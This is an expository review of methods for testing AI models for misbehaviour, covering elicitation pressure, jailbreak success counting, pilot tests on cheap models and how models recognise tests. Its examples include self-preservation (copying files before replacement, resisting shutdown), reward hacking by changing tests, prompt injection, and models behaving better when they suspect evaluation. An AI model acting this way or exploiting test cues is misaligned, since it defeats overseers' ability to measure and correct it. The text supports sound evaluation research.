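The targets in CoC-Seduce replied only once, so all the pressure came from the written sample. In a longer conversation, the rollout model adds its own pressure. Gupta and colleagues isolated the rollout stage in Bloom by keeping the scenarios fixed. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three of the odd traits the team had planted in altered Claude models, and four models ran them. Opus 4.1 also judged all the transcripts, and the team ran every experiment three times.

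They compared the rollout models by separation, the difference between the altered model's score and the ordinary model's, which is a better measure than the altered model's score alone. Suppose the altered model scores 9 and the ordinary model 8 with one rollout model, while with another they score 8 and 2. The second rollout model shows much more clearly which model has the trait, because the first also draws out the behaviour from the model that was never given it.

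With the increasingly peppy model, GPT-5 achieved a separation of about 1 point, compared with about 6 for the others, so an evaluator using GPT-5 would nearly have missed a habit that was certainly there. Because the scenarios were the same, the ideation model can't have caused the difference. A trait like this takes several messages to develop, so it may depend on how the simulated user responds to its first signs.

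Opus 4.1 produced the largest separation across the three traits. It had also written the scenarios and scored the transcripts, which may have increased the separation. A model might act out its own scenarios more easily, or recognise more of the behaviour in conversations it had steered.

Pushing harder does not always bring out more of the behaviour. In Bloom's tests of self-preferential bias, the judge also rated how forceful, persuasive or manipulative the rollout model was. Gupta and colleagues found that greater force did not bring out more bias, however long the conversation was. But this comparison may hide a real effect, because a rollout model pushes hardest when the target resists. The most forceful conversations will therefore tend to involve the most resistant responses.

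Pressure probably matters most in borderline scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some nearly always brought out the behaviour and others almost never did. Scenarios with middling average scores varied most from run to run, and small differences in the conversation could change their results. This is partly because an average close to 1 or 10 leaves little room for variation. But the pattern still suggests that a slightly more insistent rollout model would change the results of the middling scenarios and have little effect on the rest.

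A model can also be forceful in one experiment and mild in another, depending on what it is given to read. Slater and colleagues used Grok 4.5 as both auditor and target in tests of reward hacking, with 20 runs in each condition.

| Extra material for the auditor | Average reward-hacking score |
|---|---|
| A real codebase for inspiration | 1.32 |
| None | 4.78 |
| The target's transcripts from a related benchmark, with the benchmark's abstract | 9.07 |

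The target's average score ranged across most of the ten-point scale, even though the model did not change. The transcripts were meant to teach the auditor about the target's habits, but most of the increase appeared when the auditor received only the abstract. A short description of how another team had provoked the behaviour seems to have been enough to produce most of the effect. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking. The drop caused by a codebase, however, recurred in three of the four pairings of auditor and target.

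They suggest that the codebase may have limited the scenarios the auditor came up with, in which case the score dropped because the auditor failed to find the behaviour. Alternatively, the greater realism may have made the target behave better, which would make the lower score a better estimate of what the target would do in real use.

The same auditor is not always the more forceful one. In the sycophancy tests without extra material, Grok 4.5 as auditor drew higher scores than GPT-5.6 Sol did when the target was DeepSeek V4 Flash, but lower scores when the target was Grok 4.5 itself, although the confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

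### A worst case or an ordinary tendency

A high elicitation rate can mean that the evaluator found a way to make the target misbehave, or that the target often misbehaves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem in research on jailbreaks, where studies report the share of harmful requests that a method gets a model to answer. Some studies make one attempt per request. Others make many and count a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has a probability p of working, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

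1 − (1 − p)^k

One study they criticise compared a method that had 392 attempts per request with a rival that had one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The first method's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 published requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high level of randomness, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The study that published the requests had reported a 31 per cent success rate for single attempts on the same model, although it used a different judge.

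Petri's rollback raises the same issue. If the target gives in to a request 10 per cent of the time, an auditor that can roll back and try five times has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The transcript may contain only the successful attempt. It is good evidence that the target can behave this way, but an evaluator who counted such transcripts would overstate how often it does.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that adversarial testing can be valuable as an "existence proof" even when it does not measure anything. For the most serious behaviours, an existence proof may be more useful than a measurement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research should put limits on the worst outcomes, because a system that performs very well on average can still have rare and severe failures. A single case of a model sabotaging its developer's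 research would matter even if it took a thousand attempts to produce.

However, the elicitation rate from a forceful test is an average over difficult situations, not a worst case, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that reporting only average performance under attack is also inadequate. In CoC-Seduce, for example, an evaluator who had tested the 22 targets only on Claude's samples might have taken 8.7 per cent as the result of a hostile test. Gemini's samples would have doubled that rate, and a fourth writer's might have doubled it again.

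The rate from a forceful test is also a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" did little better than chance at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues also tried to convert scores on these prompts into rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. For GPT-5.4, the representative conversations gave a more accurate rate than the converted scores in six of nine categories of disallowed content, including all four where the rate had changed by at least half. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and adversarial testing, which the company still uses.

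Which model looks better can depend on which of the two kinds of result is used. The table shows the share of required rolls that each of four targets in CoC-Seduce waived, averaged over the three writers.

| Target | Neutral wording | Pseudo-logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.09% | 21.70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69% | 3.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.17% | 9.03% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.33% | 43.14% |

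Qwen3-235B-Instruct was the most reliable of the 22 targets when players stated their actions plainly, but the sixth worst when they argued with pseudo-logic. Gemini 3 Flash made more mistakes than Qwen on plain statements and fewer than half as many on pseudo-logical ones. If players used only these two styles, Qwen would be the better referee until about 24 per cent of their statements were pseudo-logical, and Gemini 3 Flash would be better above that. A single average would hide this difference, and would depend on how many persuasive samples the researchers included.

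### Choosing the rollout model that elicits the most

Some evaluators test several candidate rollout models and choose the one that produces the highest scores. Ayad and colleagues used this criterion, weighed against cost. It makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a behaviour is possible. If the aim is to measure how common the behaviour is, choosing a model for its high scores biases the estimate upwards.

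The rule favours rollout models that pressure every target, including targets with little tendency towards the behaviour. It also favours candidates that scored high by chance in the selection test or happened to suit the judge. And it can reward scenarios in which a perfectly reasonable response counts as misbehaviour.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an example of that last problem in the 160 requests they reused. In some categories, models answered 80 to 94 per cent of the supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak. One request in the adult-content category was for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. A selection rule based on the highest score would have favoured these requests over harder and more meaningful ones.

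Strong elicitation is useful because a weak test can miss behaviour that exists. GPT-5's result in the Bloom experiment is the best evidence for this, because the researchers had planted the trait and knew it was there. In a real evaluation, researchers don't know in advance whether the trait is present. Slater and colleagues left resistance to shutdown out of their main study because pilot runs produced very little of it. The low rate alone can't show whether their targets seldom resist shutdown or their auditors were bad at provoking it.

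Weak tests also make it harder to tell targets apart. The formula used earlier gives expected rates of 3.2 per cent for the GPT family and 1.7 per cent for the Gemini family on GPT's game samples, a gap of 1.5 points. On Gemini's samples, the rates are 25.8 and 13.4 per cent, a gap of more than 12 points. Simula warns about the opposite problem, auditors so strong that nearly every target fails.

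Both sides have a point, but the argument for strong elicitation does not justify choosing the rollout model with the highest score. The evidence that GPT-5 had missed something came from comparing an altered model with an ordinary one. A rollout model chosen for how well it separates the two has to elicit the behaviour only from models that have it. Even so, this separation is an imperfect guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the setting that best separates two models may involve more pressure than most users apply.

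Evaluators can deal with that by deliberately varying the pressure. Chen and colleagues worded each action in four ways, so their results can show that Qwen3-235B-Instruct is reliable with plain statements but easily swayed by bad science. In the server scenario, an evaluator could write one version that only tells the target it will be replaced, one that mentions the spare server, and one in which an engineer urges the target to save itself. A target that copies its files only in the last version has a different problem from one that copies them in all three, but a test using only the last version would give both the same score.

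## What a cheap target can tell us about other models

An evaluator who writes several versions of the server scenario, each with more pressure than the last, will often try them on a cheap target before paying to test a stronger, more expensive one. To learn anything about the stronger model from that trial, the evaluator has to assume that the scenarios that bring out the behaviour in the cheap model, and only those scenarios, will also bring it out in the stronger one.

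The inference from a cheap model to a stronger one holds under three conditions. The cheap model must understand the scenario well enough to face the choice in it. It must misbehave for the same reasons as the stronger model. The evaluator must not have used the cheap model's results to choose which scenarios to keep.

### When the cheap target misses the conflict

In the server scenario, a small model that finishes the backup without reading its mail misses the notice that another model will replace it, and the judge gives it a 1. The score is correct, but it doesn't show what the model would have done after reading the notice.

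For behaviour that depends on noticing such a conflict, the elicitation rate has two parts:

elicitation rate = share of runs in which the target finds the conflict × rate of misbehaviour in those runs

Suppose a cheap target finds the replacement notice in 30 per cent of runs and misbehaves in half of those, for an overall rate of 15 per cent. A stronger target finds it in 90 per cent of runs and misbehaves in a fifth of those, for an overall rate of 18 per cent. The cheap target looks slightly better behaved overall, but it is two and a half times as likely to misbehave when it finds the notice.

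*ClawsBench* (2026) tested office agents in simulated workspaces where some documents hid instructions that an agent should not follow. In 7,224 runs, only one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, explicitly recognised such an instruction. In every other case of resistance, the agent had never reached the hidden text. Similarly, *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes how agents may "fail safely" on harder tasks because they cannot plan well enough to complete them, so a more skilful model that was equally willing would do more harm.

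*K2-Horizon* (2026) has the most detailed comparison of model sizes, though it covers only one family. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence ran six of its own models through the same 311 agent tasks, 254 of them malicious. The models ranged from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters (learned numbers), a rough measure of size. The 32-billion-parameter model gave no usable harmful help in 59.1 per cent of the malicious tasks, and the largest model in 58.3 per cent. But the 32-billion-parameter model completed only 66.7 per cent of the harmless tasks, compared with 86.0 per cent for the largest. The K2 Team concludes that the similar safety scores partly reflect "an absence of capability rather than a presence of restraint".

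The smallest model's results were more erratic. The table shows how often three of the models gave no usable help with directly malicious requests.

| Type of task | 0.9 billion | 32 billion | 375 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites | 90.0% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| Writing malicious code | 37.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Running malicious code | 0.0% | 30.8% | 23.1% |

The smallest model looks the safest on websites and the least safe with code. The K2 Team suspects that this model partly failed to operate the websites. The percentages imply that the categories contained only about 20, 8 and 13 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so different results in a few runs could change the models' order.

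Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording how often the target found the conflict and calculating the misbehaviour rate only for the runs where it did. The comparison is still imperfect, because a small model probably finds the notice mostly in the simplest scenarios, while a strong one finds it in nearly all of them.

### When the cheap target loses track of its instructions

A weak model can also look worse than it is. Suppose the system prompt forbids the target to copy anything off the main server. Forty messages later, the target, a small model, copies the backup to a second server because that is the quickest way to finish the job. The judge may score this as self-preservation because the forbidden copy was made shortly before a shutdown. If the model no longer makes the copy when the evaluator repeats the rule just before the decision, it had probably lost track of the rule,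 and a stronger model might never have broken it. This test is only suggestive, because a reminder could also restrain a model that remembered the rule.

*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found that agents often struggle with logins, redirects and changing web pages, and that the large amount of page text this produces distracts them from recognising unsafe behaviour. In such runs, judge models sometimes took a tool error to mean that the agent had failed the task, even when it had already reached the point where it could do harm. Scores for a cheap target that makes many technical errors will therefore probably be less reliable.

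Some behaviours decline more than others as models get smaller. In the K2 Team's chat tests, the average score for refusing plainly harmful requests fell only from 0.976 for the largest model to 0.873 for the smallest. Below 7 billion parameters, scores fell further for recognising physical hazards, resisting sycophancy and getting facts right. A small model is therefore a better stand-in for a large one in tests of plain refusal than in tests of sycophancy.

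### When the behaviour changes with ability

Results from a cheap target are falsely reassuring if the behaviour becomes more common in stronger models. In 2022, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* reported that larger models more often repeated back a user's preferred answer and expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. An evaluator who tested only a small model would have underestimated these tendencies in larger ones.

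Newer models show no single direction. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on newly generated prompts.

| Measure (higher is better) | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 93.8% | 85.5% |
| No false answer to a factual question | 46.4% | 85.6% |
| Help with harmless requests that look risky | 96.3% | 99.7% |
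| Private information withheld | 29.8% | 25.4% |

Deniz and colleagues read some of the larger model's replies to harmful requests and found that it would add an ethical disclaimer and then supply the harmful content in full. Someone who had piloted on the 1B model would have been too optimistic about how the larger model handled harmful requests and much too pessimistic about its false answers.

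Two other studies found stronger models behaving worse, though by modest margins. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B on a 15-point safety scale, averaged over the same 300 queries. The two models come from different releases, so size may not be the reason. *LiveClawBench* (2026) traced much of the unsafe behaviour of capable agents to doing too much, such as combining private information from several services or altering files they should have left alone. The most capable model it tested scored 51.3 out of 100 for safety and the safest scored 59.5, but these scores come from only 12 cases.

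*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had 12 models run competing simulated businesses and found almost no correlation between their commercial skill and how often they sent misaligned messages (rank correlation −0.07). With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. But together with the mixed results above, the finding suggests that evaluators can't correct a cheap model's rate by scaling it up or down by a standard amount.

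The choice of developer may matter more than size. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which places agents in situations where a harmful action would protect them or their goals, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved at an average rate of 54.6 per cent and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro at 62.1 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly misbehaved at all. The cheap Gemini model would have been a fair guide to the larger one but useless for predicting Sonnet's behaviour. Models from the same developer can also differ widely, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did in Bloom's self-preservation test.

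Even when two models misbehave at similar rates, they may be responding to different parts of the scenario. *AM-Bench* varied whether the agent faced a threat and whether it had an opportunity to act against its instructions. Most models misbehaved most often when both were present. For GPT-5.4 mini and the still smaller GPT-5.4 nano, an opportunity alone sometimes had as much effect or more. An evaluator who developed the server scenario on GPT-5.4 mini might drop the replacement notice as unnecessary and keep only the second server with free space, even though the notice is the part most likely to affect another target.

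### Keeping only the scenarios that work

A pilot leaves the evaluator with some scenarios that brought out the behaviour and others that did not, and it is tempting to keep only the successes. Suppose there are 200 scenarios. The cheap target has a weakness for 40 of them, in which it misbehaves 60 per cent of the time. In the other 160 it misbehaves 10 per cent of the time. One run of each scenario will produce, on average:

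40 × 60% + 160 × 10% = 24 + 16 = 40 cases of misbehaviour

The cheap target's rate is therefore 20 per cent. The evaluator keeps the 40 scenarios that produced those cases and runs them again:

(24 × 60% + 16 × 10%) ÷ 40 = 40%

A stronger target misbehaves 30 per cent of the time in every scenario.

| Scenarios (hypothetical) | Cheap target | Stronger target |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 20% | 30% |
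| The 40 kept, counting the cheap target's pilot runs | 100% | 30% |
| The 40 kept, with new runs | 40% | 30% |

The stronger target behaves worse than the cheap one on the full set of scenarios but looks better on the selected set. New runs remove the effect of chance in the pilot results, but the selected set still contains too many scenarios in which the cheap target tends to behave badly.

The outcome is different if both models are weak in the same scenarios. Suppose the stronger target misbehaves 70 per cent of the time in the 40 risky scenarios and 20 per cent of the time elsewhere, which is again 30 per cent overall. Its rate on the selected scenarios is then 50 per cent. The ranking is still correct, but both rates are too high.

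Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues documented this effect in reading questions in *Beat the AI* (2020). They paid people to write questions and kept only those that a particular model got wrong, building separate sets against three models (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, from weakest to strongest). Each model therefore scored zero on its own set. But when the researchers retrained BERT on the same data from a different random starting point, the new copy answered 19.7 per cent of the BERT set exactly right, so some of the difficulty was specific to the original copy.

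The selection also affected comparisons between models. After the same training, RoBERTa scored 48.9 per cent on the questions selected against BiDAF, 31.3 per cent on those selected against BERT, and 16.1 per cent on those selected against RoBERTa. RoBERTa beat BERT by about seven points on BERT's set but lost to BERT by about one point on RoBERTa's set. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models for selection, to depend less on any one model.

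Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, automated the selection. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy questions out of four existing tests. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the tests harder for all the models. On one test, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering, and none scored above 45 per cent after the strongest model had filtered it. The rankings became unstable, partly because the scores were closer together. Nearly every model fell several places when it took a test that it had filtered itself, and none rose.

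The filters also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. The same could happen with behavioural scenarios, where the cheap target may fail because the right response is unclear. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to select it.

More recent work examined using weak models to select questions for testing strong ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used the results of 30 models to choose the most informative tenth of the questions in each of seven benchmarks. They then measured how closely the ranking of other models on that tenth matched their ranking on the full benchmark, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

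The method scored 0.835 when the 30 models used to select questions resembled the ones being ranked. When the 30 came from the weaker half of the models and the ones being ranked came from the top 30 per cent, it scored 0.511, which was worse than the 0.758 from choosing questions at random.

Part of that drop came from a formula for predicting full scores, which Bowyer and colleagues had also fitted to the weaker models. An older method that uses only a weighted average fell less, from 0.744 to 0.687, but it too did worse than random choice. Excluding one developer's models from the selection and then ranking them lowered agreement only slightly, from 0.814 to 0.798. For exam questions, a gap in strength therefore mattered more than a change of developer, but the large differences between developers in AM-Bench suggest that this may not hold for behaviour.

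### What happened when SSP-Bench changed its panel

SSP-Bench gives a more encouraging result. Its software writes new prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents. A panel of three small open models, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters, answers each batch, and the software uses their results to adjust the difficulty and choose the topics of the next batch. Deniz and colleagues rebuilt two of their benchmarks with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as the panel instead.

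For hallucination, meaning false answers to factual questions, the two versions produced nearly identical rankings. Kendall's tau was 0.969, which means they put about 98 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order. The safety rankings also agreed closely, with a tau of 0.928, or about 96 pairs in 100, even though the panel of small models refused 58.6 per cent of the prompts on average and the replacement panel refused 76.8 per cent. The average difference in a tested model's refusal rate was only 0.1 percentage points.

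The safety experiment also compared how difficult each prompt was for the two panels. Across 1,626 prompts, the panels' difficulty ratings had a rank correlation of 0.692. This is moderate agreement, and the true correlation may be higher because a rating based on only three models is coarse.

The result is less general than it looks. The panel had limited influence, since it guided the writing but a separate, larger group of open models, which Deniz and colleagues did not change, helped choose the final prompts. The software also aimed for medium difficulty and for prompts on which models differ, whereas an evaluator who keeps only successful scenarios is selecting those in which the target fails. Deniz and colleagues call the replacement panel "frontier", but all three of its members are their developers' smaller, faster models.

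The hallucination result is probably the stronger one, because the two hallucination benchmarks had no questions in common, whereas the comparison of individual safety prompts suggests that the safety benchmarks shared many. For safety, changing the panel made no more difference than running the software again. Repeat runs with the same small panel agreed at about 0.93, judging by Deniz and colleagues' stability scores.

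These results support using small models to guide the writing when other models help choose the final set, but not letting one cheap target decide which scenarios to keep. Deniz and colleagues tried only one alternative panel, and their prompts were mostly single questions and requests. They did not test long scenarios in which a target has to find a notice in a mailbox.

### What a pilot can settle

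A pilot on a cheap target can show that the pipeline works, meaning that the simulated tools return sensible output, the rollout model stays in its role, and the judge's scores match a person's reading of the transcripts.

A pilot can also reveal whether the scenarios vary. If some nearly always bring out the behaviour and others never do, they differ in a way that affects at least one model's behaviour. Uniform results are weaker evidence that the scenarios are alike, because a target that never opens its mail may treat 50 very different scenarios the same way. An evaluator should therefore hesitate to delete scenarios that had no effect on the cheap target, since they may be ones that only a capable model can understand.

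The pilot cannot establish how often another model misbehaves, where it ranks or whether a behaviour is absent. If a cheap target never misbehaves in 50 independent runs, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its misbehaviour rate on such scenarios is below about 6 per cent. A thousand more runs would tighten that limit but leave the stronger model's rate just as uncertain. The stronger model may also differ in how often it recognises the scenario as a test.

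A small trial on the stronger model is more informative. At the invented prices used earlier, 20 runs with a strong rollout model and a strong target would cost about $5.50. The evaluator should draw the 20 scenarios at random from the full set, because choosing those in which the cheap target misbehaved would bring back the selection problem. Twenty runs without misbehaviour would be compatible with a rate of up to about 14 per cent, but a trial of this size would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

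## When the target recognises the scenario as a test

One target may believe a scenario that another recognises as a test. In the server scenario, a weak target may believe that the replacement notice and the conveniently empty second server are real, while a stronger one may conclude that somebody planted them. If the stronger target then leaves its files alone, the judge records good behaviour, but the evaluators still don't know what it would do if the notice were real.

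The realism of a scenario depends mainly on the models that write and run it and on the material they have to work with. Noticing a flaw depends on the target. The same scenarios can therefore measure ordinary behaviour in one target and behaviour under examination in another. The elicitation rate mixes the two:

elicitation rate = share of runs with suspicion × rate in those runs + share of runs without suspicion × rate in those runs

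Suppose targets A and B would both copy their files in 40 per cent of runs if they believed the scenario, and in 5 per cent if they suspected a test. A suspects a test in 10 per cent of runs and B in 80 per cent:

A: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%

B: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

B's rate is a third of A's, although the two would behave identically whenever they believed the situation was real.

Some models seem to behave better when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion and 39 per cent of the others. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, because an obviously dangerous request is both easier to refuse and more likely to look like a test. Suspicion can also lead to unsafe behaviour. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct,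 guessed that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and then poured it.

### Which targets mention testing

For Bloom's benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues had the judge look for unprompted remarks by the target about testing. Only four of the 16 targets made them repeatedly: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. The same evaluator wrote the scenarios for all 16, so a change of scenario writer can't explain the difference.

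The list includes the cheap Haiku 4.5 but not several more expensive models, so price doesn't predict awareness well. In *SayDo*, too, most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, not the more expensive models.

Neither result shows that the other targets believed the scenarios. Models often make such remarks in their reasoning, but Gupta and colleagues switched reasoning off for the targets in the sycophancy benchmark. In *SayDo*, the GPT models rarely returned any reasoning, and Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries, which contained no sign of suspicion.

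### The realism win rate

A measure that doesn't depend on remarks is the realism win rate, which Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used to compare ways of running Petri. A judge model reads two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ranks them by realism. The evaluator repeats this with many real transcripts:

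realism win rate = comparisons in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic ÷ all comparisons

A test that beats 5 of 25 real transcripts has a win rate of 20 per cent. If the judge cannot tell tests from real use, the rate should be about 50 per cent.

Kissane and colleagues preferred this to asking the judge to rate one transcript at a time. When they tried single ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values.

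The win rate still depends on which real transcripts the evaluator uses. Sonnet 4.5 ranked real conversations containing harmful requests as less realistic than real coding sessions. A test of dangerous behaviour could be ranked as less realistic than an everyday coding session because of its subject alone. To reduce this problem, Kissane and colleagues also used a mixed set of 30 transcripts, with ten coding sessions, ten conversations involving harmful requests and ten in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation.

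*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the target as the judge, so the win rate measures how well that model can recognise its own tests. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 audited three Claude targets using about 150 of Petri's seed instructions. The awareness score is a judge's average rating of the target's remarks about testing, converted to a 0–100 scale.

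| Target | Realism win rate | Awareness score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 19 |

Haiku 4.5 mentioned testing the most but was by far the worst at telling the audits from real use. Its win rate of 66 per cent means that it usually judged the audits more realistic than the real transcripts. An evaluator who used only the win rate might have considered Haiku a safe choice of target even though it often suspected a test, while one who counted only remarks would have ranked it the most aware of the three models. A small model may be bad at comparing two long transcripts but still able to notice something odd while working.

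### How fragile the win rate is

The win rate also depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. The researchers who paired Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Haiku 4.5 to save money compared each of ten Petri audits with ten real conversations from WildChat, in both orders. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, the audits' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher if the audit came second. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

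The researchers then had the same judges rate each transcript on its own. No audit had a higher average rating than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of zero. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, even with the order balanced, the win rate was 28 to 45 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4 to 7 per cent with Opus 4.5. Reading a second transcript seems to have made the judges less certain about the one they would otherwise have identified. The researchers recommend balancing the order and using the win rate alongside other measures.

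Kissane and colleagues' results partly support the assumption that the choice of auditor and target matters little in a study of judges. They ran ten audits on Sonnet 4.5 and ten on DeepSeek V3.2 with the same auditor and seed instruction, and changing the target had no notable effect on the judges' performance. The assumption is weaker for the auditor, since they found that Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than Haiku 4.5 did.

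A 30 per cent win rate therefore means little unless the evaluator names the judge and says how they chose the order. Improvements are more trustworthy when measured with the same judge, the same real transcripts and a balanced order.

### Removing the signs of a test

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic distinguished two sources of suspicion. Some cues come from the environment, such as implausible user behaviour or inconsistent tool output. Others come from the task, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information. An evaluator can remove the environmental cues without changing what the scenario tests, but the task's suspicious features are often necessary to bring out the behaviour being tested.

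Anthropic added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting. Staff also revised the seed instructions by hand. They added specific names and places, cut phrases suggesting that nobody was watching, and made opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and had them appear later. Anthropic then tested the changes on ten targets.

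| Change | Median drop in awareness on Claude models |
|---|---|
| Revised seed instructions | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These are relative drops, so the two changes together would reduce an awareness rate of 20 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. Most targets misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed or ignored the opportunity because it now came later and among mundane material. Part of the apparent improvement in behaviour therefore occurred because the scenarios failed to deliver the test.

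### Giving the auditor real material

Kissane and colleagues tested Petri's library of real prompts, tools and code. They wrote five scenarios in which a user asks the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, including one that no honest fix can pass. They ran each scenario ten times, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The average win rate rose from 4.6 per cent without the library to 32.8 per cent with it. The judge described the audits as "too clean" less often, but flagged inconsistent tool output slightly more often, probably because a larger codebase is harder for the auditor to track.

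The library did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 altered the tests. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the target, the rate rose slightly, but the error bars were large. Slater and colleagues, however, found that reward hacking fell when Grok 4.5, as the auditor, had a codebase. When they reused Kissane and colleagues' five scenarios, it also fell in most pairs of models. This second drop was clear on a ten-point scale, but scoring the same audits with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no question showed only a non-significant hint of it. The original null result may therefore be partly due to a coarse measure, as well as to the choice of models.

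Real material helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would prevent its own shutdown, adding the library left the win rate against the mixed set of transcripts near zero. Making the seed instruction more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0 per cent, and doing both raised it to 19.3 per cent.

*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the same division in tests of three Claude models. The institute ran summaries of real coding tasks through its modified version of Petri, and the models could not reliably tell the resulting sessions from the originals. When asked, however, they could still tell scenarios about sabotaging safety research from ordinary use.

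### Why realistic messages were not enough

In conversational audits, an obvious remedy is to make the simulated user write more like a person. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a test of this idea in five sycophancy scenarios. The researchers gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which is not trained as an assistant, many real opening messages from WildChat, each with a short description. Petri's auditor could then request a message by describing it and choose from the versions Llama generated. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor and Sonnet 4 the target.

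When the judge saw only the opening message, the win rate rose from 23 to 47 per cent, close to what guessing would produce. The win rate for whole conversations did not improve.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21 per cent of comparisons before the change and 7 per cent after it, but it continued to cite the harmful subject and the neatness of the story. Real people in a crisis seldom escalate in tidy steps that each test the assistant a little further. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited the harmful subject but rarely a neat story, so a neat story seems to be a genuine sign of an audit.

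### Letting the target criticise the auditor

Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, critique refinement, revises the auditor's actions one at a time across the whole audit. The auditor drafts its next action, and a copy of the target explains what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor rewrites the draft, and another copy of the target picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor developed four drafts in parallel, each through two rounds of criticism, and a copy of the target then chose among the four results in a knockout tournament. Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout.

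| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The criticism mattered more than the number of drafts. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor write several drafts without criticism, realism barely improved. Spending a similar amount on longer audits with many rollbacks also worked less well than critique refinement. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of those audits had a win rate of 18 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for critique refinement on the same comparisons. The longer audits did produce worse behaviour in their worst branch, so they remain useful when the only aim is to find failures.

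A copy of the target that helps to write the test can also change what the test measures. With GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In a smaller experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one job at a time. Only replacing the critic brought the audits back to their subject. About 9 per cent of GPT-5.5's critiques took account of the test's specific aim, compared with 49 per cent of Opus 4.8's. The realism gains remained when the researchers counted only the audits that had stayed close to their instructions.

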